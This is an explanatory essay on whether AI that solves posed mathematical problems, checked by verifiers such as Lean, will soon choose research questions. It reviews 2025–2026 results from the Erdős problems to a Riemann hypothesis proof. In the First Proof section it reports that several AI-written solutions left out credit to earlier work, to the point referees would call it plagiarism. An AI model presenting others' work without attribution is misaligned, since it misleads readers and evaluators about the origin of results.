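# Solving Posed Mathematical Problems and Choosing Research Questions: Two Forecasts for AI

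## Solving a stated problem and choosing what to study

Mathematical research involves both solving problems and choosing which ones to work on. A posed problem is one that someone has stated precisely enough for others to recognise an answer. Problem selection means deciding which questions, definitions or directions deserve work, and it includes inventing new questions. The same people have usually done both, so mathematicians had little practical reason to distinguish them.

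Since 2025, AI systems have solved posed problems of rapidly increasing difficulty. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. It is much less clear whether AI will soon be good at choosing problems too. The most demanding version of that skill is starting a research programme, a connected series of questions, concepts and results that others take up and extend over years. A research programme would be AI-originated if an AI system both produced and chose its founding question or concept, without taking it from a person's prompt or list.

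### Proofs, and programs that check them

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that someone suspects is true but nobody has proved. A proof is a chain of reasoning that derives a statement from axioms, definitions and earlier results. A theorem is a statement that has a proof. For example, Euclid proved the theorem that there are infinitely many primes by showing that the product of any finite list of primes, plus one, has a prime factor that is not on the list. A lemma is a smaller theorem proved on the way to a larger one.

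Most proofs are prose, and the reader fills in the small steps. A formal proof leaves none to fill in. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and a very short one looks like this:

`theorem add_nothing (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := rfl`

Everything before `:=` is the statement, that adding zero to a natural number n gives n. Everything after it is the proof, which here uses the definition of addition. A small program called the kernel checks that the proof establishes the statement and rejects it if any step fails. Long proofs work the same way but draw on thousands of earlier theorems, many from a shared library called Mathlib. Alpöge's proof runs to 17 million lines, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

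The kernel checks that a proof is valid, but it can't check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. OpenAI published 372 groups of mathematical results in October 2026, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, noted that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. (For the Riemann hypothesis, people did make this check, with two independent tools.) A proof can also pass the kernel before anyone fully understands it. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard pointed out that this is still true of Alpöge's proof, as the International Business Times reported in *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Finally, the kernel doesn't measure what a theorem is worth, and it checks a proof of n + 0 = n by the same standard as a proof of the Riemann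 hypothesis.

A verifier is any procedure that checks whether a proposed answer is right. Lean's kernel is a very good one. Another is a program that compares a final answer with a stored one, which the benchmark FrontierMath uses. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) observed in *First Proof* that FrontierMath's answers are integers or symbolic expressions, which makes them easy to grade automatically and convenient for training. Expert referees are also a verifier, though a slow and labour-intensive one. First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems whose solutions they have not yet published, brought 30 referees together for two days in June 2026 to grade 39 solutions. One of the organisers, Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, counted "how hard it is to check these solutions" among the main findings, according to Moskowitz in *First Proof's second batch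 of math problems test AI*.

Reinforcement learning uses a verifier's results to train a model. The model writes an attempt y at a problem x, and the verifier returns a reward r(x, y), say 1 for a correct proof and 0 for anything else. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make attempts like the rewarded ones more probable, and repeats this over many attempts and problems to raise the average of r. The South Korean newspaper The Dong-A Ilbo reported in *AI, 수학 '100년 난제' 해법 제시* (2025) that Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way on about 80 million mathematical statements in Lean. While working on a hard problem, AlphaProof also generated millions of similar problems and learned from those. No person has to grade the attempts, so training can continue for as long as someone pays for the computing. But the process still needs a source of problems, and r measures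 only whether y solves x.

### From proving a statement to sustaining a programme

Abouzaid and colleagues divide mathematical research into three components: creating and selecting questions, developing theories and definitions for approaching them, and finding answers and proving them correct. A finer division is more useful for thinking about AI, because a system can take over part of a component and leave the rest to people. The rows of this table are ordered from least freedom to most.

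| Task | What a person still supplies | What would show success |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a given statement | The statement and every definition in it | A proof checker's verdict, or a referee's |
| Find an object with stated properties | The properties, often with a scoring program | The score |
| Choose intermediate lemmas | The final target | A proof of the target |
| Pick from a list of open problems | The list | A solution shows that the pick was feasible; its importance is a separate matter |
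| State a new conjecture | At most a field, or some quantities to relate | A proof or counterexample settles truth but not interest |
| Invent a definition or framework | At most some results that call for explanation | Later work that becomes possible or simpler |
| Sustain a programme | Only the existing literature | Years of work by others who take it up |

Finding an object is more open-ended than proving a statement because nobody has to know beforehand what the answer looks like. FunSearch, another Google DeepMind system, keeps a large pool of short programs that construct mathematical objects. A language model rewrites the programs, an evaluator scores what they construct, and the higher-scoring programs are used in the next round. Ju and Dong (2026), in *AI for Mathematics*, report that FunSearch found larger cap sets (collections of points in a certain kind of grid, no three of them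 in a line) than anyone had known. They also point out that such systems depend on the evaluator, which people wrote.

A system that chooses its own lemmas begins to decide what to ask. Its freedom is limited, since a lemma is good if it helps to prove the target, and the eventual proof shows whether it did. Choosing lemmas still takes skill. Most of First Proof's first ten questions were lemmas from larger works, and Abouzaid and colleagues say that it takes significant effort to identify such lemmas as the crucial steps. A system that proves one of these has been given the lemma. Proving a long theorem from its bare statement requires the system to find its own lemmas, so it is better evidence of an ability to choose, even though the target came from outside.

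In the large trials, the AI systems worked through the problems they were given. They did not even pick from a list, which would have been a limited form of problem selection. Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran an agent on 353 open problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. The agent alternates between writing proofs and checking them in Lean. According to The Indian Express, in *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. The people who compiled these lists had already decided that each problem deserved an attempt.

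When an AI system states a new conjecture, it no longer needs a person to choose the question. Until then, somebody else has written down the target, the properties or the list. This is a smaller step than it sounds, because new and precise statements are easy to produce. "The googolth prime number ends in 7" is formally a conjecture, and perhaps nobody has stated it before, but it is not worth working on. The important step is producing the rare statement that is, and people can easily re-enter the process there by filtering the system's output. Nikhil Srivastava of the University of California, Berkeley, another First Proof organiser, told Moskowitz of a colleague who had used AI to generate 100 questions over a few months, of which one was "really good". Srivastava himself said that this was something. But his account does not include the AI identifying the good question, which an AI-originated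 programme would also require.

Definitions and frameworks change what anyone can ask. Abouzaid and colleagues give the example of the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about which three-dimensional shapes count as a sphere. Before Grigori Perelman could prove it in the early 2000s, William Thurston had to develop a new way of thinking about geometric objects, and Richard Hamilton had to invent a new kind of dynamics to describe how they change. Neither contribution answers Poincaré's question. Ju and Dong regard this kind of abstraction as an open challenge for systems that search with an evaluator.

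The last row is the only one that no originator, human or machine, can complete alone. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) describes a slow process in which mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality, replace its first proof with the right one, connect it to its neighbours and teach it to students. He considers this stage the most valuable and the least open to optimisation by AI tools. He is discussing problem solving, and says that theory building, which he rates as at least equally significant, needs its own analysis. His point about time seems to apply to theory building too, because the evidence that a programme was worth starting arrives years after it starts.

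### Riemann's paper of 1859

Bernhard Riemann's *On the Number of Prime Numbers less than a Given Quantity* appeared in November 1859 and takes up six manuscript pages. It shows how far apart these achievements can lie. Its central object is the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Leonhard Euler had shown that this sum equals a product with one factor for each prime, so the function carries information about the primes. Riemann let s be a complex number and proved that the function extends to the whole complex plane except s = 1. He then related the points where the extended function equals zero to the number of primes below a given quantity. Some of these zeros lie at the negative even numbers, and the hypothesis is that all the others have real part 1/2.

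In modern terms, each of those other zeros adds a wave-like correction to a smooth estimate of the number of primes up to x. The correction grows roughly like x raised to the zero's real part. If every real part is 1/2, the corrections stay near the square root of x, which is as small as they can be. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Riemann's 1859 Manuscript* (2005) says that the closer the real parts lie to 1/2, the more regular the distribution of the primes.

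Riemann did not prove this or rely on it in the paper. He called it "very probably" true, a remark that the survey *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes as casual. He added that one would wish for a strict proof, but that he had put the search aside "after some fleeting futile attempts" (in the translation that Indiana University provides beside the first page of his manuscript).

Stating the hypothesis depended on a framework. The zeros in question lie where the original sum does not converge, so someone had to extend the function first. In this case, the sixth row of the table came before the fifth.

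Mathematicians then developed the theory around the paper for more than a century without proving the hypothesis. In 1896 Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin independently proved the prime number theorem, which gives the average density of the primes. The Clay Mathematics Institute traces both proofs to Riemann's ideas. The proofs required only that no zero has real part 1, which is far weaker than the hypothesis. The publisher's description of *Riemann's Zeta Function*, a book-length study of the paper, lists Landau, Hardy, Siegel, Selberg and Artin among the mathematicians the paper directly influenced.

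The 2026 proof is a third achievement. Choosing its target required no judgment by then, because the hypothesis had been on David Hilbert's list of problems since 1900 and carried a million-dollar prize. In a March 2026 interview quoted by Understanding AI, Terence Tao said that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. If they are right, a proof may introduce a new framework. Mathematicians are still reading this proof to find out whether it does, because they can't tell from the kernel's result.

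Riemann's paper is only one case, and it supports limited conclusions. It is famous because its question turned out well, and the questions of 1859 that led nowhere have left little trace. The case does show that confirmation can be slow, since the first major confirmation of the paper's worth came 37 years after publication. No procedure available in 1859 could have returned a reward for that worth.

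### The part of research that First Proof does not measure

In their June 2026 report, *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, who organise First Proof, draw a "mathematical research cycle" and describe mathematicians as people who ask new questions and develop frameworks to answer them. They say that discovering interesting conjectures, and the right concepts for approaching them, is at least as important as proving the conjectures. They test only proofs because they do not yet have "concrete proposals" for experiments that would measure whether AI systems can produce interesting new conjectures or useful definitions and frameworks.

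The lack of a similar test for conjectures seems to reflect the difficulty of designing one rather than a lack of effort. To test proving, researchers collected problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, removed any that an AI system could trace to the existing literature, ran four systems without human help, and had two or three specialists grade each solution without knowing which system had written it. Every stage of that design depends on a fixed question with a known answer, and a test of conjectures would have no answer key. Referees could judge whether a conjecture was new and looked promising, but its promise would be a prediction, and it might take decades to find out how good such predictions were.

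Scores have risen, but the higher-level tasks still have no accepted test. In February 2026 Abouzaid and colleagues called evaluating them essential. The third round, in October, again posed problems that people had already solved, and the best system answered nine of the ten correctly (First Proof, 2026). Srivastava told Moskowitz in June that AI had demonstrated aptitude only at solving. That was a fair report of what anyone had demonstrated, but without an accepted test of the other two parts, it is weak evidence about what the systems could do.

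### The question

Two kinds of explanation fit AI's record of solving posed problems. According to the verifiability explanation, AI first masters tasks whose outputs people or programs can check quickly, easily and reliably. Other accounts hold that choosing good problems requires taste, which is the ability to rank questions, concepts and proofs by how much they are likely to lead to, and tacit knowledge, which guides skilled practice although nobody has fully written it down. Moradifam (2026) similarly argues in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* that judgments of what is interesting or deep remain human and depend on taste, experience and the culture of the field. The first explanation predicts fast progress on posed problems, but the second is also consistent with it, since people with taste had picked the problems. More solutions to famous problems will therefore do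 little to decide between them, so we have to compare their predictions about problem selection. The verifiability explanation supports two forecasts. The strict forecast is that selection lags because nobody can quickly check a question's worth. The extended forecast is that selection follows soon, either because skill transfers from checkable tasks or because a proxy, such as the number of later proofs that use a result, can stand in for worth. The accounts based on taste and tacit knowledge predict a lasting gap. Does the ease of checking proofs, which may well explain why AI solves so many posed problems, give any reason to expect that AI will soon originate research programmes that others find worth pursuing?

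## What AI has solved since 2025, and who chose the problems

### The Erdős list

Much of the early record comes from one website. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, started it in early 2023 to track the questions Paul Erdős had scattered across more than 1,000 papers. Where Erdős was vague, Bloom worked out the most sensible version of the question. "Open" on the site means roughly that Bloom knows of no solution, though one sometimes exists. Between January 2024 and August 2025 he changed 111 problems from open to solved, and people had solved some of them years earlier.

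This misled several people who tried AI on the list. A claim in October 2025 that AI had solved open Erdős problems was wrong, because the model had only found solutions in the literature. That December Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, began giving batches of the problems to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof of Problem 333, believing it was the first unsolved Erdős problem that a language model had resolved by itself. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper.

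Their next attempt held up. By 4 January 2026 they had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, which asks when certain numbers divide others, and nobody could find an earlier solution. Barreto used Aristotle, a tool from the startup Harmonic, to certify the logic. GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they learned to make the problem sound easier than it was. Price also had a fresh copy of the chatbot check each solution, and repeated this until he had something workable. He says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the results, and he relies on mathematicians whom Barreto helps him find. In May 2026 both men, with Terence Tao, Jared Duker Lichtman and others, published a paper resolving Problem 1196, on the possible size of sets in which no number divides any other.

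In January, a Google DeepMind team used the company's Gemini model to go through 700 conjectures that Bloom had listed as open. The team reported nine old solutions that people had forgotten and four new ones. In May, a second DeepMind team, Chaudhuri and colleagues, reported that their Lean-based agent had resolved 9 of 353 Erdős problems at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. This team included only problems that someone had already written in formal logic.

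### Tests with known answers

This confusion is less likely with benchmarks, because the people who write the problems already know the answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath in July 2025, when the best model at the time solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

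First Proof is closer to research, since its questions came up in the contributors' own work. Its organisers called the first batch an informal experiment and ran the second as a proper benchmark, testing ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and three harnesses (programs that run a model repeatedly and manage its attempts). Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* that at least seven of the ten problems in the second batch had at least one solution that received a passing grade, and that for three problems the AI's argument differed from the contributor's existing one. They add that several solutions left out so much credit to earlier work that the referees would have called them plagiarism from a human author.

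### From unit distance to the October release

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that, for any fixed ε > 0, the maximum is below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The model constructed arrangements, for arbitrarily large n, with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for some fixed δ > 0. It used algebraic number theory, which nobody had successfully applied to this problem before.

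Nine mathematicians commented on the result in a companion paper, which also gave a streamlined human version of the proof. Tim Gowers wrote in it that he would have recommended the result to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation". Within weeks mathematicians had substantially improved the result, and four of them, including Bloom, applied related techniques to another Erdős conjecture, which holds that any finite set of numbers must have either many different sums or many different products. They found sets of real numbers that have fewer of both than the conjecture allows. The version for whole numbers remains open. Quanta Magazine notes that the original paper listed its author only as "OpenAI", so the byline doesn't show who picked the problem.

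The human role is clearer for the Jacobian conjecture. According to the conjecture, a map defined by polynomials has an inverse also defined by polynomials if a certain determinant of its derivatives is a nonzero constant. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago suggested the problem to Levent Alpöge, who gave it to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 during the football World Cup final on 19 July. The conjecture turned out to be false. Several independent mathematicians have verified the disproof, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

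In August, OpenAI reported ten advances by Astra, then unreleased, including solutions to three Erdős problems. Anthropic reported an unrequested result the same month. According to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, its staff had told a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude instead raised a lower bound in a closely related question about the zeros of the zeta function from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic called this an "unintended byproduct" of the request. Claude offered to write up the finding and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. Anthropic mathematicians Alpöge and Ralph Furman then examined the work, and another employee, Eric Easley, worked with Claude on a Lean version.

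The September result was more famous and more contentious. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity u and pressure p of a fluid change:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f,  ∇·u = 0

Here ν is the viscosity and f is an outside force. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether it can "blow up", with some quantity growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI announced a blow-up for the forced version, in which f is not zero. According to To Pontiki's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη βρίσκει λύσεις που οι μαθηματικοί αναζητούσαν επί αιώνες* (2026), OpenAI had run 10,000 agents for 88 hours, then spent 17 hours checking the solution in Lean. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimated that formalising the 166-page paper by hand would take 132,800 person-hours.

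Who chose this problem, and why then, is in dispute, though on either account it was people. Simon Willison recounts on his weblog that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked on related questions for almost a year, with heavy use of Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. They published blow-ups for several related fluid equations hours before OpenAI's announcement. Their approach came from a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) also records. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up its proof after learning of their method, and OpenAI denied all the allegations.

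The Lean check leaves a gap here too. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argued in October that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof. If they are right, the formal theorem may still hold, but Lean has not confirmed the written argument. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result, a blow-up with no outside force. That day, by Torres's summary, Tao judged the written proof readable but incomplete.

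Sources give different counts of the manuscripts in OpenAI's October release. The company's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), gives 722, Understanding AI gives 706, and other sources give 719. Withdrawn or merged manuscripts could explain these differences. Some figures are about half as large because they count problems or results instead. To Pontiki reports 372 open problems, and Torres reports 377 results, which makes roughly two manuscripts per problem.

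People gave the AI little guidance in this release. Torres notes that Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine reported that most of the results came from a single prompt. These results were checked less thoroughly than those on the famous problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer counted complete Lean certificates for 42% of the 372 groups, or about 156. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) says he downloaded all the Lean proofs and found them internally consistent, though he does not claim to understand them. On 12 November, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London noted that many of the October results had still not gone through the tests that compare a proof with its intended statement. Readers have to rely on the prose for the other 58%, and OpenAI itself warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

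### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge chose the Riemann hypothesis himself. In a statement released on 20 November, he called it "a principal guiding light" and said that a proof had turned out to need far more mathematics than he had imagined as a student. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces long extracts from the statement, which suggest that he had wanted to solve the problem for years before he had Claude to work with.

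He also chose the starting point, Sergei Stepanov's 1969 elementary proof of an analogous statement about curves over finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements. André Weil had first proved the statement in the early 1940s using much more advanced methods. For a suitable curve y² = f(x) over a field with q elements, the number of solutions differs from q by at most a constant times √q. This bound parallels the square-root error that the Riemann hypothesis allows in a count of the primes.

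Stepanov's method uses the multiplicity of a polynomial's zeros to bound the number of points in a set. For example, (x − 3)² has a zero of multiplicity 2 at x = 3 because the factor x − 3 appears twice. Stepanov constructs a nonzero polynomial of degree D that has a zero of multiplicity at least m at every point he wants to count. Such a polynomial has at most D zeros, counted with multiplicity, so if there are N points, then Nm ≤ D and N ≤ D/m. The hard part is making m large while keeping D small.

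To show that a zero has high multiplicity, one differentiates the polynomial repeatedly, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number, so Alpöge needed a substitute. He writes that he had been combining two ideas in a simpler "toy" setting, and that he "guided us to the right situation analogous to that toy setting". These ideas led him and Claude to examine chains of theta lifts. A theta lift turns an automorphic form, which is a highly symmetric function, into another defined on a different space. Each lift in the chain was meant to serve part of the purpose that multiplicity serves in Stepanov's method.

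Claude suggested how long the chain should be. Number theorists often count primes through the von Mangoldt sum

ψ(X) = Λ(1) + Λ(2) + … + Λ(X),

where Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. The hypothesis allows this sum to differ from X by about √X, apart from logarithmic factors. For a sum of length X, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts. Alpöge thought this would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and he says that tens of such moments occurred.

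Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits Alpöge with finding the chain and Claude with its length, but Alpöge's wording ("led us to examine") makes it less clear who found it. His timeline begins on 6 October with an OpenAI announcement about a "Stepanov determinant", so AI-generated mathematics from a rival company may have helped prompt the work. It ends on 16 November with the generalised hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of functions related to the zeta function. By then, he says, Claude "far outpaced me". He admits in a footnote that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them "might make zero sense". The mathematician Steven Strogatz called the pair "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest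 Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Everything known about this division of labour comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude but had little reason to understate his own part.

The correctness of the formal proof does not depend on his account, because several separate programs have checked it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes checks he ran at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, Lean's kernel accepted every one, and the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checker accepted the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran similar checks. According to Mint, the Lean and Mathlib communities used other checkers too, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof.

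Much of the original length turned out to be unnecessary. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines, a cut of 99.6% according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. It proves the same five theorems, and Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted it. (Many news reports also repeated Alpöge's remark that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. He said on 23 November that he had been joking, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis*.)

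Human understanding is further behind. The guide Rubinstein wrote with three AI systems is 265 pages long. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and some supporting estimates, then reduces that inequality to thirteen other hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. On 2 December, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, posted a six-page note that sets out the logical core, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute will consider awarding the prize only after publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*.

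On 20 November, the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a rival proof of the generalised hypothesis, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found in it with the help of AI models.

### Counting the failures

A list of successes can't show how often the systems fail. Quanta Magazine's account of the unit distance result, for example, doesn't include the number of problems the same model tried and failed to solve. From outside, a laboratory that tries 100 famous problems and announces one solution looks the same as a laboratory that tries only one and solves it. Four trials do include the total number of problems attempted.

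| Trial | Problems tried | Reported outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 Erdős conjectures | 4 new solutions | 0.6% |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues, May 2026 | 353 Erdős problems | 9 solutions | 2.5% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 problems | 372 groups of results | About 9% |
| Jenne and colleagues, 2026 | 200 recent conjectures | 125 candidate solutions | 63% |

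The steep rise in the column of shares can't be read as a trend because the problems and the standards for success differ. For example, a proof that Lean has checked is far better evidence than a candidate that only another language model has checked.

The last row is the only random sample. Jenne and colleagues collected conjectures from mathematics preprints that had mostly appeared since February 2026. They used language models to discard any that looked already settled, which left 1,924. They then drew 200 papers at random and one conjecture from each. GPT-5.6 Sol tried every conjecture first, with the full paper and web search. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro then tried the unsolved ones, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those that still remained. Both received the earlier output. No model received mathematical guidance specific to the problem. The median cost per conjecture was between $0.41 and $1.71 in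 each pass.

The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. A fresh copy of the same model reviewed each one and passed 84% of them, about 105, which is just over half of the sample. No experts checked them, so the true rate could be much lower.

Some of these successes also have little mathematical value. One model refuted a number theory conjecture with the trivial group, which has only one element, and another "literal counterexample" was a graph with a single point. The mathematicians who posed those conjectures had probably meant to exclude such cases and forgotten to say so. Recent conjectures are also often easier than open Erdős problems, which people have usually had decades to solve. The sample does show that AI can now make a plausible attempt at a large share of what mathematicians casually write down as unknown, but it is much weaker evidence of how often AI will solve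 deep problems.

Naming a target in advance gives some protection against selective reporting. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that it was reasonable to ask whether earlier results came from AI solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. He thought the Riemann hypothesis was different because people had singled it out beforehand as a warning sign. The Clay Institute's list, which nobody drew up to suit AI, supports him to some extent. Of its seven problems of 2000, six were still open at the start of 2026, and AI systems have since had a large part in claimed solutions of two. But laboratories still choose which of the six to attempt, and they need not announce their failures on the other four.

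### Counterexamples and known techniques

People often play down this record by saying that AI mostly finds counterexamples or applies known techniques in new places. The first claim is partly true. The unit distance and Jacobian results are counterexamples, and a Navier–Stokes blow-up is a similar kind of construction. Alpöge also used AI to find an object that an influential 1996 paper had declared impossible, according to Quanta Magazine, although mathematicians have only begun to work through that proof. In the random sample, counterexamples outnumbered proofs by about 1.3 to 1.

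That is a modest majority, and it does not hold for the harder cases. In the third pass, on the conjectures that two models had failed to settle, Astra Pro produced 11 proofs and 6 counterexamples. No single example could have established the better bound on the zeta zeros or the Riemann hypothesis itself, so an AI system that could only search for counterexamples would not have proved them.

The evidence better supports the part about known techniques. Jenne and colleagues report that roughly 60% of the counterexamples from the first two passes that survived review were "off-the-shelf", meaning that a specialist would have had them on a standard list of things to try. The rest were standard constructions. A copy of the model that found each counterexample classified it, so the exact figures deserve caution. The third pass typically gave less obvious modifications. The responses contained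 many lemmas but very few new definitions.

The unit distance proof applies a known technique in a new place, and leading mathematicians admired it for that. Much good human mathematics does the same. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. It is still unclear whether the chain of theta lifts is a new idea that others can build on. In an early sign that it may be, the company Axiom Math announced an extension of the method to further zeta functions on 29 November. Root.cz reports that Axiom's Lean code compiles but relies on three outside results that somebody still has to compare with the published theorems.

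### Who posed, chose and steered

The table sets out the human part in each case. "Steered" covers prompting and guidance during the work.

| Case | Who posed it | Who chose it for the AI | Who steered | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős 728, January 2026 | Erdős | Barreto and Price, from Bloom's list | Barreto and Price | Aristotle; literature search |
| Erdős 1196, May | Erdős | Price and Barreto | Price, by prompting | Mathematicians, some of them co-authors |
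| 353 Erdős problems, May | Erdős | Chaudhuri and colleagues, from Bloom's list | Nobody, problem by problem | Lean |
| First Proof, second batch | Contributing mathematicians | The organisers | Nobody | Expert referees |
| Unit distance, May | Erdős | OpenAI | OpenAI; details unclear | Nine mathematicians |
| Jacobian conjecture, July | Ott-Heinrich Keller, 1939 | Mathew and Alpöge | Alpöge | Independent mathematicians |
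| Astra's ten results, August | Erdős for three of them | OpenAI | OpenAI; details unclear | Details unclear |
| Bound on zeta zeros, August | Earlier number theorists | Nobody; staff had asked for the Riemann hypothesis | Anthropic staff at the outset | Two company mathematicians; Lean |
| Forced Navier–Stokes, September | Mathematicians; on the Clay list since 2000 | OpenAI | OpenAI, with 10,000 agents | Lean; match with the paper disputed |
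| October release | Authors of about 4,000 problems | OpenAI | Mostly one prompt each | Lean for 42%; little for the rest |
| 200 sampled conjectures | Authors of recent papers | A random draw | A fixed procedure | A language model |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Riemann | Alpöge | Alpöge, then increasingly Claude | Lean and several independent checkers |

People posed every problem in the table and chose nearly all of them, singly or in bulk. Nobody picked the randomly drawn conjectures individually, but the mathematicians who wrote the source papers had already decided that each one was worth printing. Claude's bound on the zeta zeros is the one real exception, since nobody had asked for it. Even there, the question and the previous record were already in the literature, and the request about the Riemann hypothesis had led Claude to that area.

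People set both problems, but the AI systems made some of the decisions about method. OpenAI's model applied algebraic number theory to the unit distance problem, and Claude chose the length of the chain that Alpöge found so startling. Mathematicians would credit either decision to a colleague's judgment. However, Alpöge himself chose Stepanov's argument as the starting point.

How much people steer the models has not fallen steadily. Most of the October results needed one prompt, while the Riemann proof a month later took an expert about six weeks of work with the model. Hard problems still seem to benefit from a person who knows which approach to try.

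## The verifiability explanation and what it predicts about choosing questions

The problems that AI has solved since 2025 were all posed by humans, and their answers are all much easier to check than to find. According to the verifiability explanation, this second feature is why AI solved them so soon.

### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Some proposals take far longer to check than to make. For example, anyone can suggest a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people in general.

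Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five conditions. The first is objective truth, meaning that everyone agrees on what a good solution is. Verification should also be fast, taking seconds per solution; scalable, making it possible to check many solutions at once; and low in noise, so that the verdict closely matches the solution's real quality. The last condition is a continuous reward, which makes it possible to rank solutions to the same problem instead of only marking them right or wrong.

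Wei uses "law" and "proportional" loosely, since he offers no unit of verifiability and no measured curve. His main evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that virtually all the popular ones meet the first four conditions. But he also says that a benchmark that failed those conditions would struggle to become popular. This weakens his evidence, because even if AI were making equally good progress on tasks that are hard to check, there would be few popular benchmarks to show it.

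People can make a task more verifiable by doing some work beforehand. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a good set of tests for a program. Kim, in *Rethinking Verifiability*, points out that without the answer key, checking the final answer to a competition problem is almost as hard as solving it.

### How cheap verdicts produce skill

One common rule in reinforcement learning compares each attempt at a problem with the average for a batch of attempts:

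change in parameters ∝ (r − r̄) ∇ log p(y | x)

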